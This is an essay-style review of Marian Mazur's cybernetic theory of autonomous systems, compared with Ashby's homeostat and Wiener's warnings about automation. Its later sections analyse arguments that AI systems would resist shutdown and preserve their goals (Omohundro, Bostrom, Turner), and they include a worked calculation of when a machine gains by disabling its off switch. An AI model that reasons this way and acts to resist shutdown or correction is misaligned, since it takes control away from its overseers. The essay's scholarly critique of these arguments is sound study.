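# Marian Mazur's theory of autonomous systems and later ideas about self-preserving machines

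## What Mazur meant by an autonomous system

Marian Mazur (1909–1983) was a Polish electrical engineer who founded the Polish school of cybernetics. His main contribution was a theory of autonomous systems, which can steer themselves and counteract the loss of that ability. He began with human character in mind, but stated the theory in terms general enough for animals, organisations and machines. Decades later, writers on artificial intelligence asked the related question of whether a machine built for some ordinary task would come to protect its own operation.

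Mazur took his engineering degree in Warsaw in 1934. In 1942, according to physicsoflife.pl (2010), a Polish website, he became interested in using concepts from automatic control to describe mental processes, especially character, and he wrote the first version of his theory. The manuscript was destroyed in the Warsaw Uprising of 1944. After the war he made his career in electric heating, and he did not publish the theory until his book *Cybernetyczna teoria układów samodzielnych* ("A Cybernetic Theory of Autonomous Systems"; Mazur, 1966). *Cybernetyka i charakter* ("Cybernetics and Character") followed in 1976 and applied the theory to human psychology. A corrected second edition (Mazur, 1996) came out after his death.

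Cybernetics is the study of steering, and of the signals that steering depends on, in machines, living things and societies. Its central idea is feedback, in which the effect of an action influences the next action. Negative feedback opposes a change, as when a cyclist who leans too far shifts weight back. Positive feedback adds to a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the noise builds to a howl. Cyberneticists study the functions of a system's parts rather than what the system is made of, so the same diagram can describe a cell and a company. Węgrzyn (2013), in *Modelowanie systemów autonomicznych i optymalizacja ich sposobów na przetrwanie*, stresses that anyone who describes how a system steers must also consider how much energy it has to do so.

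### The definition

Mazur defined the term using simpler ones. *Charakter w perspektywie psychocybernetycznej* (Biernacka, Obidziński and Zaborek, 2023), a psychology paper, gives his definitions with page references to the 1976 book. A system is a set of elements and the relations between them (p. 39). Steering (*sterowanie*) is the behaviour of one system that leads to particular changes in another (p. 97). An autonomous system is one that can steer and can counteract the loss of its ability to steer (p. 147).

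The relevant kind of steering here is self-steering. This seems slightly at odds with a definition that mentions "another system", but the two are consistent if the parts of a system also count as systems. The whole system then steers itself when one of its organs changes the state of another.

The definition contains two conditions, and a thing can meet one without the other. A washing machine steers itself in a modest way through filling, heating and spinning, but nothing in it counteracts a worn bearing or a pulled plug. A block of granite lasts longer than a mouse, but it steers nothing, so it has no ability to steer to lose.

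Granite also shows why Mazur's theory is about more than lasting. An autonomous system preserves its ability to steer. It must continue to exist to do so, and Biernacka and colleagues treat the two as the same thing. They write that the system makes changes in itself so that it can go on steering itself, "that is", so that it can last as long as possible in its surroundings. Węgrzyn is more exact and makes steering part of survival, which for him means keeping the ability to influence the surroundings and to steer oneself so as to obtain a supply of energy.

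A thing can also go on existing after it has stopped being autonomous. Wyleżałek, in *Procesy globalne*, a Polish sociology book of 2026, applies the theory to whole societies and states that systems that lose the ability to steer cease to be autonomous. Her example is a society whose energy and food have come under the control of an outside organiser. (In the theory, an organiser is whoever or whatever steers a system towards a purpose, and an autonomous system is its own organiser.) The people, fields and power stations are still there, but the society no longer steers itself.

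Mazur's autonomous system steers itself "in its own interest", as Węgrzyn puts it. Own interest is a technical term for whatever keeps the system in functional equilibrium, the state in which its processes neither die out nor grow out of control, and so keeps it able to steer itself. A system can have such an interest without wanting or feeling anything. Węgrzyn also writes that an autonomous system "likes to live", meaning that it steers itself so as to last as long as possible. The quotation marks around both phrases are Węgrzyn's.

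### Six organs and two lines

Mazur held that every autonomous system, whatever it is made of, has the same organisation at the highest level. It has six organs, each with one function. The examples from an animal are only illustrations.

| Organ | Function | In an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Receptor | takes in signals from the surroundings | eyes, ears |
| Correlator | processes and stores information | brain |
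| Alimentator | takes in energy from the surroundings | mouth, gut |
| Accumulator | processes and stores energy | fat and other reserves |
| Effector | acts on the surroundings | muscles |
| Homeostat | maintains functional equilibrium | deeper brain regions, glands |

The organs form two lines, as Bielecki (2016) describes in *Cybernetyczna analiza zjawiska życia*. Information passes from receptor to correlator to effector, and energy passes from alimentator to accumulator to effector. The effector needs both, because the information line determines what kind of reaction occurs and the energy line determines how strong it is. To catch a rabbit, for example, a fox must both see it and have the strength to chase it.

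The homeostat connects the lines by exchanging influences with the correlator on one side and the accumulator on the other, each time in a loop of negative feedback. (The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had earlier built a machine of the same name; Mazur's homeostat is an organ in a general scheme.) Węgrzyn explains how it works using a number called reactivity, which measures how an organ transforms what reaches it. The correlator and the accumulator have a reactivity of +1, so they pass influences on unchanged. The homeostat has a reactivity of −1, so it inverts them. If the influence on it grows, it acts to reduce that influence, and if the influence shrinks, it acts to increase it.

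When an animal has not eaten, the energy in its accumulator falls, and so does the accumulator's influence on the homeostat. The homeostat inverts this change, so activity in the correlator rises. The animal becomes restless and searches for food. If the search succeeds, the alimentator refills the accumulator, the accumulator's influence on the homeostat recovers, and the restlessness subsides. Without the inversion, low energy would reduce activity, so the animal would get less food and lose still more energy, until the process faded out.

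The opposite danger is a process that reinforces itself. In Mazur's correlator, every flow along a path increases the path's conductivity. This is how the system learns, but it also makes a path already in use easier to use again. The homeostat's inversion restrains this process. It counters excess and shortage only within the homeostat's range of sensitivity, and a shock outside that range can end the equilibrium.

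Mazur took some of the names for these influences from psychology, calling those between the homeostat and the correlator "reflection" and "emotion". The names show that he expected the scheme to be useful in that field. He deliberately included no direct connection from the effector to the homeostat, so the system can detect the effects of its own actions only by observing its surroundings.

### Energy, power and old age

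Each of these operations uses energy, including the handling of information, which involves recording, transmitting and reading signals. An autonomous system therefore needs power just to keep steering. It also loses power constantly, because concentrations of energy tend to even out with their surroundings. Mazur treated this as a slow decline in the quality of the material the system is built from.

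He wrote the total power of the system as a product, in the notation that Biernacka and colleagues reproduce:

P = v · a · c

Here c is the amount of material (its mass), a is the quality of the material, and v is power per unit of mass, which Węgrzyn specifies further as power per unit of mass and unit of potential. Part of this total goes on covering losses. Mazur called that part idle power:

P₀ = w · c

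where w is the power lost per unit of mass. What remains is disposable power, which the system can use to act on its surroundings, and so to get more energy:

P_d = P − P₀ = (v · a − w) · c

If v·a is three times w, two thirds of the system's power is disposable. If the quality of the material then falls by half, v·a drops to one and a half times w. Disposable power drops to a quarter of what it was, because the losses stay the same.

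A system can respond by growing. Mazur described the growth of mass by c = c_g(1 − e^(−Ct)), where t is time, c_g is the limiting size and C is a coefficient of expansion, and the decline of quality by a = a₀e^(−At), where a₀ is the initial quality and A is a coefficient of ageing. Mass rises quickly in youth and then levels off, while quality falls throughout. Disposable power climbs, peaks and declines. When v·a has come down to w, the whole of the power goes on losses, nothing is left for acting on the surroundings, and the system dies of old age. (Biernacka and colleagues print the condition for death as P_d = P₀, which cannot be right beside v·a = w, since that makes P_d zero.)

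Węgrzyn attributes this death to the rising idle power of a larger body. In the formulas, however, mass multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels out of the condition v·a = w. Under these equations, a bigger system has more available power while it lives, but it does not live longer. It would live longer only if its material aged more slowly, its starting quality were higher or its losses were smaller.

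Mazur thought that a system does best to gain mass fast in childhood and then stop, because this gives a higher peak of disposable power than growth that only replaces losses. He attributed the growth to the homeostat. Węgrzyn reports that computer experiments by a team around Ryszard Tadeusiewicz did not support this account, because the simulated systems could limit their growth but never did. He concludes that a lack of space may be what halts growth, and points out that the homeostat in Mazur's diagram has no means of building mass. Bielecki found a similar gap. He writes that the six organs were enough for automatic devices and for the adult mind, but that a living thing also grows, repairs itself and reproduces, so he had to add three more organs to the scheme.

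### Trying the definition on cases

A wall thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches a boiler on and off. It steers, since it brings about particular changes in another system, but it keeps the room steady rather than itself. It has no organ for obtaining energy and does nothing when its battery runs down, so it is not an autonomous system. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because some thermostats have a warning light that prompts the householder to change the battery, and this is, in a minimal sense, a device for counteracting the loss of the ability to steer.

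A bacterium easily qualifies as an autonomous system because it senses chemicals, takes up nutrients, keeps reserves and regulates its own interior. In Bielecki's extension of the theory, a bacterial-type cell is the smallest known living system. He excludes viruses from Mazur's class because they have no accumulator.

Bielecki explains that "energy" in cybernetics covers all the means a system needs to operate, so a firm's energy includes its money. Income then enters through the alimentator, reserves sit in the accumulator, and the homeostat is whatever cuts spending when reserves run low. This description works well enough until the owner decides to close a healthy firm and keep the cash. The firm has chosen to end itself if the owner is part of it, but if the owner belongs to the surroundings, an outside organiser has been in charge all along. The theory gives no rule for separating a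 system from its surroundings, and Węgrzyn even remarks that the observer creates systems.

An unmanned vehicle that manages its own battery is the hardest of these cases, but Bielecki has no doubt that it qualifies. He writes that technical systems such as autonomous robots are autonomous in Mazur's sense, and that in current unmanned vehicles the electric battery and the fuel tank together make up the accumulator. The other parts are easy to identify: cameras for receptors, a charging socket for the alimentator, a computer, motors, and a routine that ends the trip early when the charge gets low.

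Having the organs may not be enough to make the vehicle an autonomous system. Mazur defined such a system by its ability to counteract the loss of its ability to steer, and the vehicle does a version of this when it returns to charge. But it makes its trips for its owner, and it recharges to stay useful to the owner. Judged by whether it acts in its own interest, it looks more like a well-designed instrument with an outside organiser.

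A system can serve somebody else's purpose and still be autonomous, though. A cart horse works for its owner and is fed by its owner, yet it is an autonomous system on any reading of Mazur. The horse differs from the vehicle in what happens when the work conflicts with its equilibrium. A horse driven too hard slows, refuses or bolts. A vehicle ordered on a one-way trip will run until it stops, if its designers gave the mission priority over the battery routine. Its homeostat holds the charge steady only when doing so doesn't conflict with somebody else's purpose. If the battery routine overrode any order instead, the vehicle would come much closer to what Mazur described, with exactly the same parts. Bielecki's classification is therefore sound as a description of structure, but listing a system's organs does not establish whose interest its steering serves.

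### Reception and scientific standing

Few people outside Poland have heard of Mazur's theory. Bielecki, who considers it highly original, writes that it never entered worldwide scientific discussion, even though Mazur had shown that he could apply it. But Bielecki published his own extension of the theory in English in 2015, and the literary scholar Piotr Sadowski used Mazur's account of character to interpret Shakespeare's tragedies.

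The theory still has a following in Poland, mainly in psychology, education and sociology. Budajczak (2021), in *Education in Cybernetic Illumination by Marian Mazur*, endorses Mazur's criticism of mass schooling. Szymańska (2024), in *Exploring the connections between dissociation and psychosis*, uses the homeostat and its feedback to explain how those conditions develop. An earlier study modelled anorexia in Mazur's terms. Biernacka and colleagues report that its author thought the theory had promise as an explanation but also had serious limitations and was difficult to use. These works take the theory as given and apply it to their subjects.

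Biernacka and colleagues tried to test the theory using one of its quantities, the dynamism of character, which Mazur defined as D = log(C/A), where C is expansion and A is ageing. People with high dynamism spend energy freely, while people with low dynamism hoard it. Mazur expected everyone's dynamism to fall with age, at different speeds. The researchers turned his descriptions into a questionnaire and gave it to about 55 people with an average age of just under 30. Dynamism scores correlated positively with answers typical of the spending types (0.41 and 0.61) and negatively with answers typical of the moderate hoarders (−0.63). The researchers call the results consistent with the theory.

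That is weak support, because both sets of scores come from the same questionnaire, whose authors based the items on Mazur's own statements. The agreement mostly shows that people describe themselves consistently. Nobody measured expansion, ageing or power. The one outside check was age, which correlated significantly with only one scale, that of the most extreme hoarders, and only weakly (0.29). The theory's clearest prediction is that dynamism changes with age, but the dynamism score showed no significant relation to age, although a sample this small and young could easily miss one. The authors say that the pilot cannot support final conclusions.

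Another weakness of the definition is that it can be stretched to cover very different things. Węgrzyn looked for the smallest possible autonomous system by simplifying the diagram step by step. He argues that a separate accumulator is unnecessary, because any element can store some energy, and that the effector can lie outside the system. He ends with two elements that each pass half of what they receive to the other, and he finds this pattern in a marriage, in the relation between a state and its citizens, and in the bonds between the bases of DNA. He asks whether DNA is already a network of autonomous systems, but doesn't fully commit to an answer. Bielecki, however, excludes even a whole virus because it lacks an accumulator. Both men start from the same books, and the theory includes no measurement that could settle their disagreement.

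## How Ashby and Wiener described self-regulating machines

More than a decade before Mazur published his theory, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked on a similar problem. He wanted to know how a brain that works like a machine can produce behaviour that keeps an animal alive, and he built a machine to test his answer. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician whose 1948 book *Cybernetics* gave the field its name, was more concerned with what self-regulating machines might do to the people who used them.

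### Survival as staying within limits

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) started from essential variables, his term for the quantities that must stay within limits for an organism to survive. For example, by Ashby's figures, the tissues starve if blood glucose falls below about 0.06 per cent, and a level above about 0.18 per cent does other harm. When glucose runs low, adrenaline makes the liver release more, and the animal's appetite grows. When there is too much, insulin makes the liver remove some, and the kidneys excrete the excess.

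Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. A cat that moves towards a fire when cold and away when hot is behaving adaptively. He applied the same test to roofs, windows and car brakes, which all narrow the range of temperatures or stresses a human body has to endure.

Survival is then a kind of stability. Ashby remarked that an animal whose behaviour always kept its essential variables in range could die only of old age. Mazur later wrote equations for this kind of death. Ashby also raised the objection that, if survival is the test, the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He admitted that this was not easy to answer, and said that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

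### Ultrastability and the homeostat

Feedback keeps a system stable only if it is connected the right way round. An automatic pilot connected to the ailerons in reverse makes every roll worse until the aircraft crashes. Ashby wanted a machine that would stop making this kind of mistake.

Ashby's solution was ultrastability. When an important variable moves too far out of range, the system changes its own internal settings at random until the variable comes back. The changes then stop because nothing triggers them any more. No part of the system has to recognise a good setting. In a living thing, the changes have to begin well before the variable reaches a fatal level.

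Ashby built the homeostat to test this reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire attached to the magnet dipped into a trough of water with a voltage across it, so the magnet's position determined how much current the unit sent out. That current passed through coils in the other three units, which pushed on their magnets. When one magnet moved, it therefore moved the others, and they in turn affected the first.

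Each incoming current first passed through two controls, one for its direction and one for its strength. With some combinations of settings, the magnets settled in the centre and returned there when Ashby pushed them, but with others they swung away faster and faster.

Ashby then let the machine change these settings itself. He gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions and took the settings at those positions from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

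In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so that the feedback drove the magnet away from the centre. The first new setting happened to restore stability. He reversed the connection again, and three settings failed before a fourth worked. In another test, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The magnets became unstable, the switches stepped, and the machine reached a new stable combination. When he lifted the fibre away, the magnets became unstable again.

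The homeostat could therefore adapt to a circumstance its designer had not foreseen, but the new settings worked only while that circumstance lasted. Ashby calculated that the designer of an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables has to make at least a thousand correct adjustments for it to be stable, while an ultrastable one needs only about six specifications. But an ultrastable system has to survive its failed trials. An aircraft with reversed ailerons might recover at high altitude, but close to the ground it would probably crash before the switches reached a good setting. Ashby also accepted that ultrastability was inadequate by itself in large systems where everything affects everything else.

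The homeostat only partly fits Mazur's definition of an autonomous system. When Ashby reversed a connection, the machine lost its ability to steer and then recovered it. But it could not obtain energy, so it could not restore its own power if it was unplugged. Ashby also chose the 45-degree limit himself, and the machine would have run just as well with a limit of 30 degrees.

### Self-preservation without a purpose

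Ashby later extended the argument from special machines to any system that follows fixed laws. Such a system tends towards equilibrium, so some of its states disappear and others remain. He wrote in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby, 1962; excerpt on Principia Cybernetica Web) that every machine "performs the corresponding act of selection" as it goes to equilibrium.

He had already described the origin of life in this way in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), in a passage quoted in the blog post *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 1* (2019). Ashby wrote that carbon and a few other elements can form combinations that reproduce themselves, so the lifeless earth was in an unstable equilibrium that a single deviation was enough to upset. Over the next two billion years, the forms that could not survive disappeared, leaving the organisms alive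 today.

This explains how self-preserving things can arise without anyone intending them. It doesn't show that they will be interesting, because a heap of rubble is in equilibrium too. Ashby had addressed this in 1952, writing that the tendency towards stability would mean little in an inert system, but a system as active and complex as the brain would preserve itself through active and complex behaviour.

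A self-preserving form also need not be useful to anyone else, because the process keeps whatever can last under the system's laws. People who want the result to serve them have to arrange the laws or the starting conditions accordingly.

Ashby did not believe that a machine could change its own organisation unaided. In an introduction to a reprint of Ashby's paper, Jeffrey Goldstein explains that everything new in the homeostat's behaviour came from its upper level, which randomly reset the lower level's connections. Mazur's self-steering involves a similar division between organs.

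### How many responses a regulator needs

Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns anyone or anything that tries to keep a system under control. Variety here means the number of different possibilities, usually measured on a logarithmic scale. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and K is the variety absorbed by passive protection, such as insulation. V(E) is the variety that remains in the essential variables. Perfect regulation would reduce V(E) to zero, leaving only one possible outcome.

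Suppose a machine can go wrong in eight ways, each of which needs a different correction, and its operator has four buttons. The operator has to use at least one button for two different faults, and the same response to different faults produces different results. The operator can therefore limit the possible outcomes to two at best. Eight faults are 3 bits and four buttons are 2 bits, so 1 bit remains. Four more buttons would remove it, and so would a protective casing that absorbed 1 bit of the disturbance.

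In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) related the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove. An operator's information therefore matters as much as the number of buttons. With eight buttons but only one warning lamp, the operator knows something is wrong but not which button to press.

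A person who regulates a complex machine must therefore have enough different responses, reduce the number of things the machine can do, or accept some unwanted outcomes. A stop button is a single response that works for every fault, but it ends everything the machine was doing, including any useful work, and the operator still has to know when to press it.

### Wiener's warning

That last difficulty is central to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*. Wiener entirely rejected the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people had concluded from this assumption that they could always step in and change what a machine does.

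Wiener's main evidence was a draughts program developed at IBM. A simple draughts program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as captured pieces and mobility. A learning program also reviews earlier games and changes the weights to match what led to wins. Wiener reported that, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such programs could clearly beat their programmer. He concluded that they escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

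This problem is more serious when a machine works fast, because people may not understand what it is doing until it has finished, even if they can eventually understand all of it. Being able to stop the machine is of little use to an operator who lacks the information to decide when to stop it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their limbs.

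Wiener also warned that people may give a machine the wrong purpose. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that controlled nuclear weapons would have to learn from war games, since nobody could train it on enough real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that people who cannot intervene in time need to make sure the machine has the purpose they actually want and not just a "colorful imitation" of it.

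Neither of these machines is trying to preserve itself. Wiener came closer to describing a conflict of interests when he compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. This comparison is less convincing than the bottle factory example because a slave already has wishes, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any.

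Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the article as the beginning of a new way of thinking about people and machines. The article appeared while computers were spreading quickly through industry. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 in 1961. Wiener returned to the subject in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book about cybernetics and religion. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he warned readers not to expect a "comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves would wait on them. He thought machines might help, but only if people met great demands on their honesty and intelligence.

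### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the draughts program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. In an extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who thought otherwise, he said, believed either in magic or that human will is an illusion. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology neither a myth nor a threat to man.

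Samuel was right that a learning program does not need a will, but Wiener's main argument did not depend on one, because the bottle factory causes harm by doing exactly what its program specifies. Ashby had made a related point in 1952 with the example of an anti-aircraft gun. The gun is wholly automatic, yet it seeks a goal, because it follows its target through every manoeuvre and corrects its errors.

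Samuel also concedes much of what Wiener needed when he mentions subsidiary intentions. A programmer can write the rules by which a program derives new aims without foreseeing those aims, just as someone can know all the rules of draughts and not see the winning move. Samuel's own program played better than he did, so he could hardly have worked out all its moves in advance.

Two decades later, Samuel (1981) wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener's fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified". He was commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener himself had denied that machines have an independent will and described their dangers as those of human stupidity in material form. The two men therefore disagreed less about will than about how much damage an obedient machine could do. Experience up to 1981 is weak evidence on that question, because few machines had been in a position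 to do what Wiener feared. Samuel noted that people had mainly used computers to store and process information, and that the automatic factory was still not fully realised.

### What Mazur added

The table compares Mazur with Ashby and Wiener on four points.

| | Ashby | Wiener | Mazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system preserves | Its essential variables, within limits | Nothing of its own; it pursues a set goal | Its ability to steer itself |
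| Where the purpose comes from | Selection, as unstable arrangements break down | People, who may specify it badly | The system's own interest |
| Are machines included? | Yes, and he built one | Yes, they are his main subject | Yes, along with animals and organisations |
| Danger discussed | To the system, from its own uncoordinated activity | To people, from speed and badly chosen goals | None in Bielecki's summary |

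Ashby had already published much of what Mazur later wrote about survival. He had defined survival as keeping certain quantities within limits, explained how feedback does this, and applied the same reasoning to animals and machines. Mazur may have reached some of these ideas independently in his wartime manuscript, but it is lost, so nobody can check. He could also have read Ashby in Polish before his own book came out in 1966, since Bielecki lists a Polish edition of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* from 1963. Bielecki cites Ashby when describing Mazur's homeostat, but neither fact establishes that Mazur took the idea from Ashby.

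Mazur added an explicit architecture, in which a single organ maintains equilibrium. Ashby insisted that stability belongs to a whole system, not to any of its parts. In a thermostat, for example, a designer can specify five of the six links between temperature and flame, and stability will still depend on the sixth. The difference between the two views is smaller than it looks, because Mazur's organ works only through feedback loops with the correlator and the accumulator.

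Mazur also gave energy a much larger role than Ashby did. Ashby assumed that the blood supplies the brain with plenty of energy, and he thought the amount of activity usually didn't matter to whether an animal learns to behave better. In Mazur's scheme, energy has its own line of organs and equations, so the theory can describe a system that has worked out what to do but lacks the power to do it.

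Mazur also added the idea of own interest. Ashby's method works for any variable that someone wants to hold steady, such as blood glucose, the roll of an aircraft or the angle of a magnet. Own interest covers only the conditions a system needs to keep steering itself, which include steady blood glucose but not the angle of a magnet in Ashby's machine. Wiener's bottle factory has no own interest either. It could ruin its owner, but nothing in Wiener's description would make it resist being switched off.

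## Why a machine might preserve itself

The controller of Wiener's bottle factory would have a reason to resist a shutdown if it could foresee one and act to prevent it, because a factory that keeps running makes more bottles. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) generalized this idea in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that even an AI system with a harmless goal may behave harmfully unless its designers take care. He expected any sufficiently advanced system to show several tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. One of these drives is self-protection.

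The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in terms of goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island, so people cannot infer a machine's final goal from its intelligence. But he thought they could predict some of its behavior because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few instrumental goals help with a very wide range of final ones. His list includes surviving, keeping one's final goals, improving one's thinking and technology, and acquiring more resources.

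Mazur included self-preservation in his definition of an autonomous system, so the definition cannot be used to predict which machines will protect themselves. Omohundro and Bostrom started with a machine built for some other purpose and tried to derive self-protection from that purpose. If they are right, an engineer might build something that behaves like an autonomous system without intending to.

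### The argument step by step

The argument needs four premises:

1. The machine has a goal that extends into the future.
2. It can usually do more for that goal if it is still running.
3. It can foresee that people may switch it off, and it has some way to affect this.
4. It chooses whatever best serves the goal, and protecting itself costs less than it gains.

Bostrom's discussion of survival rests mainly on the first two, which give the machine a reason to survive. That reason has no effect on the machine's behaviour without the others. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise such reasons.

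Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to a machine and its own survival is worth nothing. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Disabling the switch would remove this risk but reduce the value of the outcome by 0.02, perhaps because of lost time.

Leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90

Disable the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

The machine does better by disabling the switch, although survival is not itself one of its goals. If p is the chance of a shutdown, V the value of the task and c the value lost by disabling the switch, disabling it is worthwhile whenever pV > c. With these figures, the machine would leave the switch alone if p were below 2 per cent or c were above 0.10.

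The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point in Scientific American, using the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is switched off. Omohundro preferred the example of a chess robot. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood the logic easily, while some adults in his audiences stood up and shouted at him.

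The numbers also depend on what happens after a shutdown. If a second machine would then finish the task nine times out of ten, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.99, compared with 0.98 for disabling it. The first machine no longer has a reason to resist, although its goal is the same. Omohundro wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that losing one copy matters less when many are running, but that each copy would usually still want to preserve itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. If the second machine would finish the task only half the time, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.95, and disabling it is again the better choice.

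### Omohundro's drives beside Mazur's theory

| Omohundro's drive | Counterpart in Mazur |
|---|---|
| Self-protection | Yes: the system counteracts the loss of its ability to steer |
| Acquiring resources | Yes, but the homeostat also counters excess |
| Using resources efficiently | Partly: smaller losses leave more disposable power |
| Preserving goals | Partly: the system's character is rigid, but it does not plan to keep it so |
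| Self-improvement | Very little: the system learns and grows, but does not redesign itself |
| Rational economic behaviour | None |
| Avoiding false reward | None |

Mazur's and Omohundro's systems are most alike in their self-protection and their need for energy. Mazur's system must keep taking in energy because steering uses it up, while Omohundro's needs resources because it can do more with them. Mazur's system can have enough, however, because its homeostat works against surplus as well as shortage, and its growth levels off. Bostrom argued that an agent might never have enough, even if its goal were only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for them. This contrast may be weaker in practice, since the simulated systems that Węgrzyn described never limited their own growth.

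Goal preservation looks similar in Mazur's and Bostrom's theories but has different causes. Bostrom reasoned that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. In Mazur's theory, a system's character consists of rigid control properties, which its surroundings can destroy but not alter, so they persist without any calculation by the system. The theories therefore differ on whether a system could change its goals when doing so would benefit it. Omohundro suggested that a criminal system might agree to adopt law-abiding goals to avoid prison, and Bostrom expected an agent to change its goals at times, for instance to make its promises credible to a partner. A system whose character was rigid in Mazur's sense could not make such bargains.

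Omohundro's remaining drives come from economics and from thinking about software. In his *AGI 08 talk* (2009), he imagined a chess player that also wants to play draughts and has to decide how much each is worth. He concluded that such a system would express its preferences as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Mazur's homeostat only opposes changes and does not rank outcomes in this way.

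A system with a utility function could also raise its score without achieving its goal, as a chess machine would if it set its own score to the maximum without winning a game. Omohundro expected most systems to guard against this, because a false score does nothing for the real goal. Mazur's scheme is faintly similar, since the effector has no direct connection to the homeostat and the system cannot simply adjust its own equilibrium. But an animal can still quiet its hunger with something that does not feed it, and none of Mazur's six organs serves to prevent that.

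### Sacrificing itself or abandoning the task

The two explanations make different predictions when survival conflicts with the task. Suppose a space probe has a 95 per cent chance of getting a vital measurement if it dives into a planet's atmosphere, which will destroy it, and a 60 per cent chance if it stays in a safe orbit. A probe whose only goal is the measurement will dive. This is consistent with Bostrom's view that survival matters to such an agent only as a means. He considered the preservation of goals more fundamental than survival, because software can move to another body or leave a copy behind.

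According to Mazur's theory, neither the probe that dives nor the vehicle that obeys an order for a one-way trip is acting in its own interest. An observer who had watched the probe recharge its batteries and avoid debris before the dive could easily have taken it for an autonomous system. One could still treat the probe as an organ of a larger autonomous system, such as the space agency, but then the interest would be the agency's.

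Suppose a delivery robot reaches a flooded road, abandons its parcel and stays near a charging point from then on. Mazur's theory explains this as easily as it explains the bolting cart horse. Instrumental convergence can't explain it, because a robot that will never deliver anything again has no delivery to survive for. The robot would need some other goal, or would have to value survival for its own sake, as Bostrom thought humans usually do.

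A single retreat from danger would not show which explanation was right, because the robot might be saving itself to deliver the parcel tomorrow. An observer would have to see whether it went back to work when the water went down.

### Objections to instrumental convergence

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that Omohundro's reasoning implies people should fear even simple chess algorithms. They need not, because an ordinary chess program fails the third premise. It searches only through moves on a board, and none of those moves affects whether it is switched off. Omohundro limited his claim to sufficiently advanced systems, but "sufficiently advanced" is vague, and he invited the objection by choosing chess as his example.

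Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower might resist. He observed that most people file a tax return, but nobody says they have a drive to do so. They file because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. The argument that a machine might preserve itself requires only that the machine choose means to an end.

The fourth premise describes a system that compares the results of its possible actions and takes the action with the best result, but real machines may not choose this way. A system could instead work from many loosely connected habits and constraints, some of which prevent it from touching the switch whatever the benefit. Defenders of the premise can reply that a system made only of habits would be poor at long and unfamiliar tasks, which are the tasks people want machines for. This reply makes the premise plausible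 for capable agents but doesn't prove it for any particular one.

In the 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the thesis mathematically. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. For example, a machine could have four possible final states: switched off, or in one of three rooms. Each state gives a different reward, and nobody knows which gives the highest. In three quarters of the possible ways to assign the rewards to the states, a room has the highest reward, so the optimal policy is to stay on. In the remaining quarter, the optimal policy is to switch off.

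The theorems generalise this example to environments with a certain symmetry, in which one choice leaves open copies of all the options that another does, plus others. In these environments, the choice that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. Here, "most" means that among all the shuffled versions of a reward function, at least as many favour that choice as favour the other.

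This result concerns goals in general and does not show that a trained machine will resist its operators. Training rarely produces an optimal policy, and engineers do not choose rewards at random. In a related criticism, David Thorstad's 2024 paper *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* argues that showing power would help with many goals falls far short of showing that artificial agents will seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Similarly, most students do not steal exam papers, even though doing so might improve their results.

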